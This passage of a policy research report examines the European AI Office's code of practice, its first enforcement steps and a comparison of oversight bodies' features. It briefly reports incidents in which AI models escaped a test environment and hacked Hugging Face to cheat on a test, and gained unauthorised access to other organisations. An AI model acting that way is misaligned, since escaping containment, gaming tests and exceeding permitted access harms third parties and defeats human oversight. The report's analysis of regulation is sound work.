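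The office also relies on outside experts. In June 2026 the Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60, most of them academics, for renewable terms of two years. A simple majority of the panel can formally alert the office to a dangerous model, and a third of its members can authorise a request for information from a developer. The Commission can also appoint panel members directly to test a model. Before appointing any outside tester, it must consider the person's contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. This protects against capture, but it may count against some of the most skilled testers, since developers often hire them to examine new models.

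### How the code of practice was negotiated

The AI Act describes developers' duties in general terms, and a code of practice fills in the details. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they are obeying the law, while companies that don't sign have to show this another way.

The office left the writing of the code to 13 independent experts, who led four working groups. They included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and pioneer of modern AI. Nearly 1,000 companies, researchers, campaign groups and others took part. The experts produced three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and collected comments on each. They also held separate workshops with the developers that the code would cover, which campaigners thought gave those companies too much influence. The Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the legal deadline.

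The second draft of the code listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks every signatory had to assess. The third moved it to a list of risks to consider, while cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation stayed compulsory. Critics saw this as a concession to industry. There was also a legal argument for the change, since the Act reserves the term "systemic risk" for dangers specific to the most capable models, and much simpler software can also discriminate.

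OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral all signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. This was a good result for a voluntary document, and it gave the office something definite to enforce. For example, the code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, while the Act requires only that they report it "without undue delay".

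The office behaved like a negotiator throughout, but culture is not the only explanation. Under the Act, its job was to help others draw up a code rather than impose one. Both of its senior technical posts were also empty the whole time the code was being drafted, so it badly needed outsiders for the technical content. At least some of their knowledge is still available, because Bengio and three others who led the working groups now sit on the Scientific Panel.

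### Drafter, negotiator or enforcer

The office's first leaders were mostly policy writers. Its head, Lucilla Sioli, had been the Commission's director for AI and digital industry, and the head of its regulation unit had developed AI policy in the same department. Three of the office's five original units worked on robotics, innovation and AI's benefits to society. An official there could reasonably think that the main job is to help European companies adopt AI and that enforcement comes second.

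Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model makers, recalls in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office's supervision was "very cooperative" before August 2026. Some of this cooperation continued afterwards. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv, in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, that some developers had not received the first formal demands because the Commission was already in close contact with them. The Commission sent copyright questions to companies that had not published the required summary or had ignored informal requests. The office, like the Irish data protection authority, seems to prefer talking to companies before making formal demands.

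The office's procedures, however, come from competition enforcement, a tougher part of the Commission. For decades, competition officials have gathered evidence, sent preliminary findings and let the company reply before imposing a fine. In AI cases, a developer likewise gets at least 21 days to answer the findings, and its outside lawyers can normally read the whole file. These steps make a fine more likely to survive in court, but they slow each case. The office's staff come largely from policy work, and it has not yet taken a case as far as preliminary findings, so it isn't clear whether their background or the competition procedures will shape its decisions.

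### What it has found and done

The incidents of summer 2026 were the office's first serious test. According to Stan, two OpenAI models escaped from a secure test environment through an unknown software flaw and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three other organisations.

| Date in 2026 | What the Commission did |
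|---|---|
| 24 August | Sent its first formal requests for information to model makers |
| 11 September | Warned publicly that it could withdraw or recall models |
| October | Sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins |
| By late November | Asked both for more details, including how they had changed their safety practices |
| Early December | Was still assessing the replies |

The August requests covered how companies protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside testers and how they monitor a model's use after release. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright.

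A Commission spokesman was blunter in September, saying it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the office judged the documents insufficient and made formal demands. The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October. In its later questions, the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

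*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or be delayed until January.

The companies disclosed the break-ins, which the office had not detected. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act. The reporting duty may have helped, though OpenAI also told the public. The office did find some breaches itself, identifying developers that had not published a summary of their training data. But this required careful reading rather than laboratory work, and journalists had already reported that many summaries were thin or missing. The office has since opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could bring it information that companies would rather withhold.

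There is also no public example of the office making a company change a model. The companies may have tightened their tests because they expected questions from Brussels, but they had good reason to do so anyway after accidentally hacking strangers.

### Why it has not gone further

Four months is a short time to judge an enforcer, especially since some Irish data protection cases have taken years. Even so, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said after the incidents that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). His criticism came from within the party of the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. Voss thought the Commission's working methods did not suit a technology that changes so quickly, which is close to saying that its culture is the problem.

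The best explanation for the caution over OpenAI and Anthropic is that the law is new. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Both companies' models escaped during tests, so lawyers questioned in October whether the Act applied. But its article on systemic risk requires developers to deal with risks that stem from a model's development as well as its sale or use. The Commission may make a similar argument, since Bloomberg's sources said the break-ins could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That argument would be easier to win if a model involved was already on sale in Europe, and Stan describes one of the two OpenAI models as the company's flagship. An official who wants to be sure of the law before accusing a company isn't necessarily timid, since losing the office's first case in court could weaken every later one.

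Inexperience has probably mattered too. The office went two years without a scientific adviser, so it was bound to start slowly. According to Uuk's summary, New York Times journalists found that it was still building the expertise it needs. Yet its staff knew enough to reject the documents that two leading developers offered. Mätzler, whose clients have to answer the office's questions, writes that it "has done its homework".

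The evidence of political pressure is weaker for these cases than for the Act as a whole. The same journalists, who interviewed more than 20 people, reported that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act down and that von der Leyen had yet to decide whether to regulate more. The EU has postponed some of the rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. President Trump resents European fines on American companies. But according to McNeil, the Commission fined large technology companies billions of euros in the week before the AI Office's powers began, so it was willing to punish them. A Commission spokesman also threatened a recall, which would be odd if Trump's anger were decisive.

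None of these explanations fully accounts for the lack of any announced evaluation. The Commission does not need to prove a breach before it tests a model for systemic risk, and the research exemption does not protect models already on the market. In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society and other campaign groups observed that the strictest duties depend on what developers say about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The office may be following the usual order of asking questions before running tests. If it still relies on companies' own documents after a year or two, with a scientific adviser in place and 60 experts to call on, a habit of negotiating on paper will become a more convincing explanation.

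## Which organisational features predict detection and action

The European AI Office has the strongest legal powers of any AI body, but there is no known case of it changing a model. The British institute often gets flaws fixed even though it has no legal powers. Comparing all nine cases can show which features were associated with detection and which with action, though so few cases cannot prove much.

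### The nine cases compared

The table scores each body from 0 (none) to 3 (high). "Identity" is how far staff seem to see finding and stopping dangers as their main job. "Backing" is politicians' support for strict oversight. "Access" is how much of a firm or product the body could actually see. A dash means there is too little evidence for a score. The nine cases fill ten rows because the Italian and Irish authorities treated AI companies so differently that each has its own row.

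| Body | Identity | Reputation | Retention | Powers | Money | Backing | Access | Detection | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA on thalidomide | 2 | 2 | – | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Federal bank examiners | 2 | – | – | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Federal Reserve on Silicon Valley Bank | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Typical European data protection authority | 2 | – | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
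| Italian authority on AI | 3 | – | – | 3 | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Irish authority on AI | 2 | 1 | – | 3 | – | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| British financial regulators on AI | 1 | 2 | – | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 3 | 3 | – | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| CAISI | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| European AI Office | 1 | – | – | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The identity column is the least reliable. Nobody has asked American bank examiners or most data protection staff what they think their job is, so their scores are guesses based on how they worked. The low score for Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors is based on reviews written after the bank failed.

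There is almost no data on retention because oversight bodies rarely publish how long their experts stay. The AI Security Institute, for example, advertises that its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, but this does not show how long anyone stays at the institute. The Italian authority has no reputation score because its spending scandal broke after its orders against ChatGPT, Replika and DeepSeek, so the scandal cannot have influenced those orders.

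Several other scores are debatable:

- The FDA gets 2 for both outcomes because it kept thalidomide off the market but missed the pills that doctors were already handing out.
- British financial regulators get 2 for powers because they could not oversee cloud companies until the Treasury designated them.
- The AI Office's access score counts only what it has examined so far, which is mainly documents. Its legal right to test models is in the powers column. Its 0 for action covers only four months.
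- The British institute's 2 for action is generous, since developers repair the flaws it reports but none has publicly agreed to a long delay. Its 2 for backing weighs the White House's interference against strong support at home, where it helped issue the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

Half of the ten bodies score higher on detection than on action. Only the Italian authority scores higher on action, because it acted quickly on problems the press had found. Most of these bodies knew about more risks than they dealt with, so getting firms to change was more often the obstacle than finding risks.

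### Exceptions to each feature

If a feature guaranteed success, no body could have it and fail. If success required it, no body could succeed without it.

| Feature | Had it but fell short | Lacked it but succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Romania's data protection authority, which chose a strict strategy but investigated few complaints | No clear case |
| Reputation | The FDA, slow to react to Vioxx | The Irish authority, which critics call lenient but which stopped X from using the disputed posts |
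| Retention | No clear case | The FDA's thalidomide review, led by a newcomer |
| Powers | The Federal Reserve on Silicon Valley Bank | The UK AI Security Institute |
| Money | The Dutch data protection authority, whose budget grew by 62% without many more fines | The FDA in 1960, with seven full-time physicians reviewing drugs |
| Backing | The UK AI Security Institute, which lost access to new models in September 2026 | The FDA in 1960, before the White House supported a stronger law |
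| Access | The Federal Reserve on Silicon Valley Bank | The Italian authority, which relied on press reports |

No feature passes both tests. Retention seems to pass the first only because so few bodies publish figures. Identity comes closest to being necessary, since no body in the table acted forcefully without it, but that may be because observers infer identity from forceful action.

### Consistency scores for identity and powers

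Sivan-Sevilla's consistency measure, with his threshold of 0.8, can test whether a feature was enough to produce an outcome. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors score 3 for powers and 1 for action, so the overlap is the smaller score, 1. Scores from 0 to 3 give the same ratio as his scores from 0 to 1.

| Feature | Total | Overlap with detection | Consistency | Overlap with action | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
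| Identity | 19 | 16 | 0.84 | 14 | 0.74 |
| Powers | 22 | 13 | 0.59 | 11 | 0.50 |
| Both together | 14 | 11 | 0.79 | 11 | 0.79 |

On these figures, culture looks more important than law, especially for detection. Legal powers predict poorly mainly because most of these bodies had more power than they used. This is good evidence that powers alone were not enough, though they may still have helped. Powers combined with a committed staff predict action slightly better than identity alone.

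The result depends heavily on a few uncertain scores. Before Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Federal Reserve's own staff had graded its supervisors "Strong". Basing their identity score on that grade would raise it from 1 to 3 and lower identity's consistency with action to 0.67. A sceptic could also lower the identity scores of the Italian authority, whose boldness may have come from its board rather than its staff, and the AI Office by one point each. Those two changes alone would raise the consistency figure to 0.82, enough to pass the test.

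Access is easier to score without knowing how a case ended, and its consistency with detection (0.81) is almost as high as that of identity. The apparent advantage of culture over more ordinary explanations is therefore small.

Ten rows are also too few to separate the effects of seven features. If each feature were simply present or absent, there would be 128 possible combinations, and ten bodies can show at most ten of them. Even if none of the features had any effect and a coin toss decided which bodies had each one, there would be about a one in three chance that at least one feature matched success or failure in eight or more of the ten rows.

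The cases are not a random sample. Thalidomide and Silicon Valley Bank are included because their outcomes made them famous, and the AI bodies because they oversee AI. Several rows also overlap. The Federal Reserve appears twice, the Italian and Irish authorities belong to the European group, and the British and American institutes have tested a model together. The table can suggest which explanations are worth testing, but it cannot show how often they hold elsewhere.

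### Legal independence and actual independence

Larger studies have examined one of the rival explanations, that a good statute frees an agency to do its job. A statute can do this only if independence in law leads to independence in practice.

Maggetti's *De facto independence after delegation* (2007) compared 16 Western European regulators using the same fuzzy-set method as Sivan-Sevilla. Its evidence of actual independence from politicians included how often people moved between politics and the agency, how much politicians influenced the agency's budget and organisation, and whether appointments were partisan. Maggetti found that legal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence.

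Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, plotted legal independence against actual independence from politicians for 16 regulators. Legal independence accounted for only 5% of the variation in actual independence. Germany's financial regulator was more independent in practice than on paper, while Sweden's was less so.

Older agencies tended to be more independent of politicians, as did agencies with strong legal protection in countries where a government needs the agreement of several parties or institutions to act. Agencies that were active in European networks of regulators were more independent of industry, perhaps because they could get expertise and allies from abroad. The AI institutes also have an international network, which might help them in the same way.

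Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, used a larger sample of 87 agencies in 17 countries. They could not study each agency as closely, so they collected the dates when 321 chief executives took office and left. From these they calculated two warning signs of political control:

turnover = 1 / average years in office

vulnerability = share of changes of government followed by a new chief executive within six months

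An agency whose chief executives stay for five years on average has a turnover of 0.2, close to the sample average. Hanretty and Koop combined the two figures into one measure of actual independence, then compared it with the agency's legal protection, accounting for differences between countries such as size and respect for the law.

Legal independence had a modest effect on actual independence. One standard deviation more legal protection went with about a quarter of a standard deviation more actual independence. A country's respect for the rule of law mattered more than twice as much. Without adjusting for differences between countries, the correlation between legal and actual independence was only 0.03.

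The finding is somewhat fragile, because the effect of legal independence was no longer statistically significant when Hanretty and Koop counted replacements up to nine or twelve months after a change of government. Unlike Maggetti, they found no effect of an agency's age, but they warned that their data did not let them follow agencies as they grew older.

Turnover is an imperfect measure too, because a chief executive may leave for a better job, or stay for years by doing what ministers want. Still, it is easy to apply to AI bodies. Even in the least stable agency in the sample, chief executives lasted about 16 months on average. CAISI had two permanent directors in 2026, one of whom lasted four days and the other three months.

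In both studies, an agency's statute was a poor guide to how independent it really was. Culture may explain some of the difference, but the strongest influence in the larger study was a country's general respect for the law, which no agency can create by itself.

It is less clear whether independence improves results. National competition agencies in the EU enforce a common policy but differ in their legal independence. LSE's *Delegating political powers to regulatory agencies does not guarantee better policy enforcement* (2015) describes a study that compared these agencies and found that legal independence had no significant effect on foreign investment or consumer prices. However, both are indirect measures of enforcement because so much else affects them.

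Gilardi and Maggetti judge research on agencies' performance inconclusive, partly because it relies on what people remember afterwards. They cite Britain's Financial Services Authority, the FCA's predecessor, which had important powers, over 2,500 staff, and independence in law and in practice. It still failed to prevent the financial crisis, and critics blamed its "light-touch" approach. Gilardi and Maggetti also point to unclear objectives, which are the legislature's responsibility, so the failure may not have been purely cultural.

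### AI bodies that cannot act on their findings

The newest evidence on AI oversight bodies concerns their formal powers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines laws, guidance, strategies and bills in places that do not host a developer of the most advanced models. The sample includes Britain, Japan, Brazil, Kenya and the EU as a whole, but not the United States or China.

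Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions had a body for evaluating AI, and only the European AI Office could act on what it found. Researchers identified 136 provisions on testing AI or checking claims about it, but only six were in binding law. Two of those six required something of the company that built the model, one in the EU and one in South Korea. Of 31 public bodies created specifically for AI, four had enforcement powers, and one of those four existed only in a Kenyan bill.

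The rules also often fail to link detection to action. Of 39 outright bans on certain uses or capabilities of AI, 27 did not specify how to detect a breach. Fewer than a quarter of the provisions on assessing serious risks required anyone to send the results to a named authority. A company could therefore discover a danger and record it as the rules require without the overseer learning of it.

This makes culture a poor explanation for why most AI institutes achieve so little beyond voluntary repairs. Their governments never gave them the authority to do more. Schwab and colleagues describe the gap outside the EU as a lack of authority rather than capability. The AI Office's record suggests that authority alone isn't enough, at least in its first few months.

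Banks often follow financial supervisors' guidance even when it creates no new legal duty. For example, a bank that ignores the AI guidance of the United Arab Emirates' central bank risks losing its licence. An expert on Japan told the researchers that companies there understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". Habits and relationships can make weak rules effective, though the Emirates' central bank can also rely on an existing legal power.

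That influence is limited because a financial supervisor reaches only the firms it already oversees, and its reporting rules usually apply to familiar events such as fraud or a service outage. Firms may not have to report a serious AI failure that causes neither.

Schwab and colleagues based their mapping on documents rather than on what happens in practice. They did not measure the bodies' staff, budgets or technical skill, or check whether authorities act on the reports they receive. They also based their categories partly on the EU's AI Act, which they acknowledge helps explain why the EU comes out as the most complete. Their results are strong evidence that most AI bodies lack authority, but cannot show how much more these bodies would do with it.

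### Hindsight and reverse causation

Most descriptions of a bad culture come from inquiries into failures, which can mistake a common trait for a cause. Suppose that 80 of 100 agencies are cautious, and that caution has no effect on whether they fail. If ten agencies fail, about eight of them will be cautious, and an inquiry that looks only at those ten may well blame caution. To see the mistake, someone would also have to examine the 90 that succeeded, about 72 of which are cautious too.

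Knowing the outcome also changes how people describe the same conduct. If Silicon Valley Bank had survived, the months its supervisors spent gathering evidence might have looked like sound judgement. To reduce this bias, researchers could give reviewers the records of several agencies up to a certain date, without saying which ones later failed, and ask them to score the cultures. If the reviewers cannot pick out the agencies that failed, the usual account of a bad culture probably relies heavily on hindsight.

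An agency's successes and failures can also shape its culture. The FDA's reputation grew after it held up approval of thalidomide, and Boon and colleagues found that agencies became more rigid after their reputations suffered. Staff surveyed after a success will tend to be proud and confident, while those surveyed after a scandal will tend to be nervous, so the culture a survey records may be a result of the agency's performance rather than its cause.

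Money and legal powers also shape culture, as the British institute's special pay and hiring rules did. A statistical study that treats culture and law as separate causes will therefore attribute some of the law's effect to culture. But if committed staff persuade politicians to grant new powers, as Carpenter argues happened at the FDA, the study will overstate the law's effect instead.

Secrecy distorts the detection scores, making bank supervision look worse than it is, though outsiders can't tell by how much. Bank supervisors keep most of their work confidential, so there is no public record when an examiner finds a weakness and the bank repairs it. Outsiders see far more of the weaknesses that supervisors failed to get repaired.

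AI institutes vary in how much they publish. The AI Security Institute based its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* on two years of tests in fields including biology, chemistry and hacking. In July 2026 it also published an account of AI agents taking unauthorised action against real systems and people during testing. Schwab and colleagues report that the institute recorded 19 such events across ten evaluation runs. CAISI publishes little about American models, so the gap between the two institutes' detection scores may partly reflect how much each publishes.

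### What could be measured in advance

An oversight body could record several of these features before anyone knows how its cases will end.

| Measure | What to record | What changing it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Staff survey | What staff expect to happen to a colleague whose honest warning proves wrong | Leaders who publicly support such colleagues, protection from lawsuits, and probably years of different hiring |
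| Length of service | Typical years served by technical staff, and the share who leave each year | Better pay, longer contracts and more discretion, which usually need a government's consent |
| Follow-up | Share of serious findings that firms fix by the deadline | Clear deadlines and automatic escalation, plus legal powers for firms that refuse |
| Overruling | How often managers weaken a rating or penalty that examiners propose | Written reasons for each change, and a reviewer outside the chain of command |

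Follow-up and overruling are the easiest to measure first, because most bodies already hold the records. They are also closer to everyday decisions than a general question about values. At Silicon Valley Bank, a record of overruling would have shown in 2021 that examiners had considered a lower rating and officials had decided against it. One such decision proves little, but a rising rate would be a warning even if no bank had failed.

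Each measure could mislead. Examiners can improve their follow-up rate by issuing only findings that are easy to fix, so someone has to grade findings by seriousness. A low rate of overruling might mean that managers trust their staff, or that staff have stopped proposing anything managers would reject. Long service can bring officials too close to the firms they oversee. Risk & Regulation's *Are regulators the new men in black* describes the ideal as "engaged but not enmeshed". Staff are more likely to answer a survey honestly if an outside body runs it and managers never see individual answers.

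Europe's thirty or so data protection authorities would suit a proper test. Researchers could survey their staff in a single year, set the answers aside, and return three years later to count the breaches each authority found before a complaint or press report, as a measure of detection, and the orders that companies obeyed, as a measure of action. They would also need each authority's budget, workload and mix of companies, to check whether the answers predicted anything that these did not.

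Even then, a study of thirty authorities could detect only a fairly strong effect, because a simple correlation in a sample that small has to be about 0.36 or higher to be statistically significant at the 5% level. American bank supervision could provide a more sensitive test, since its rotation already allows fair comparisons across thousands of banks.
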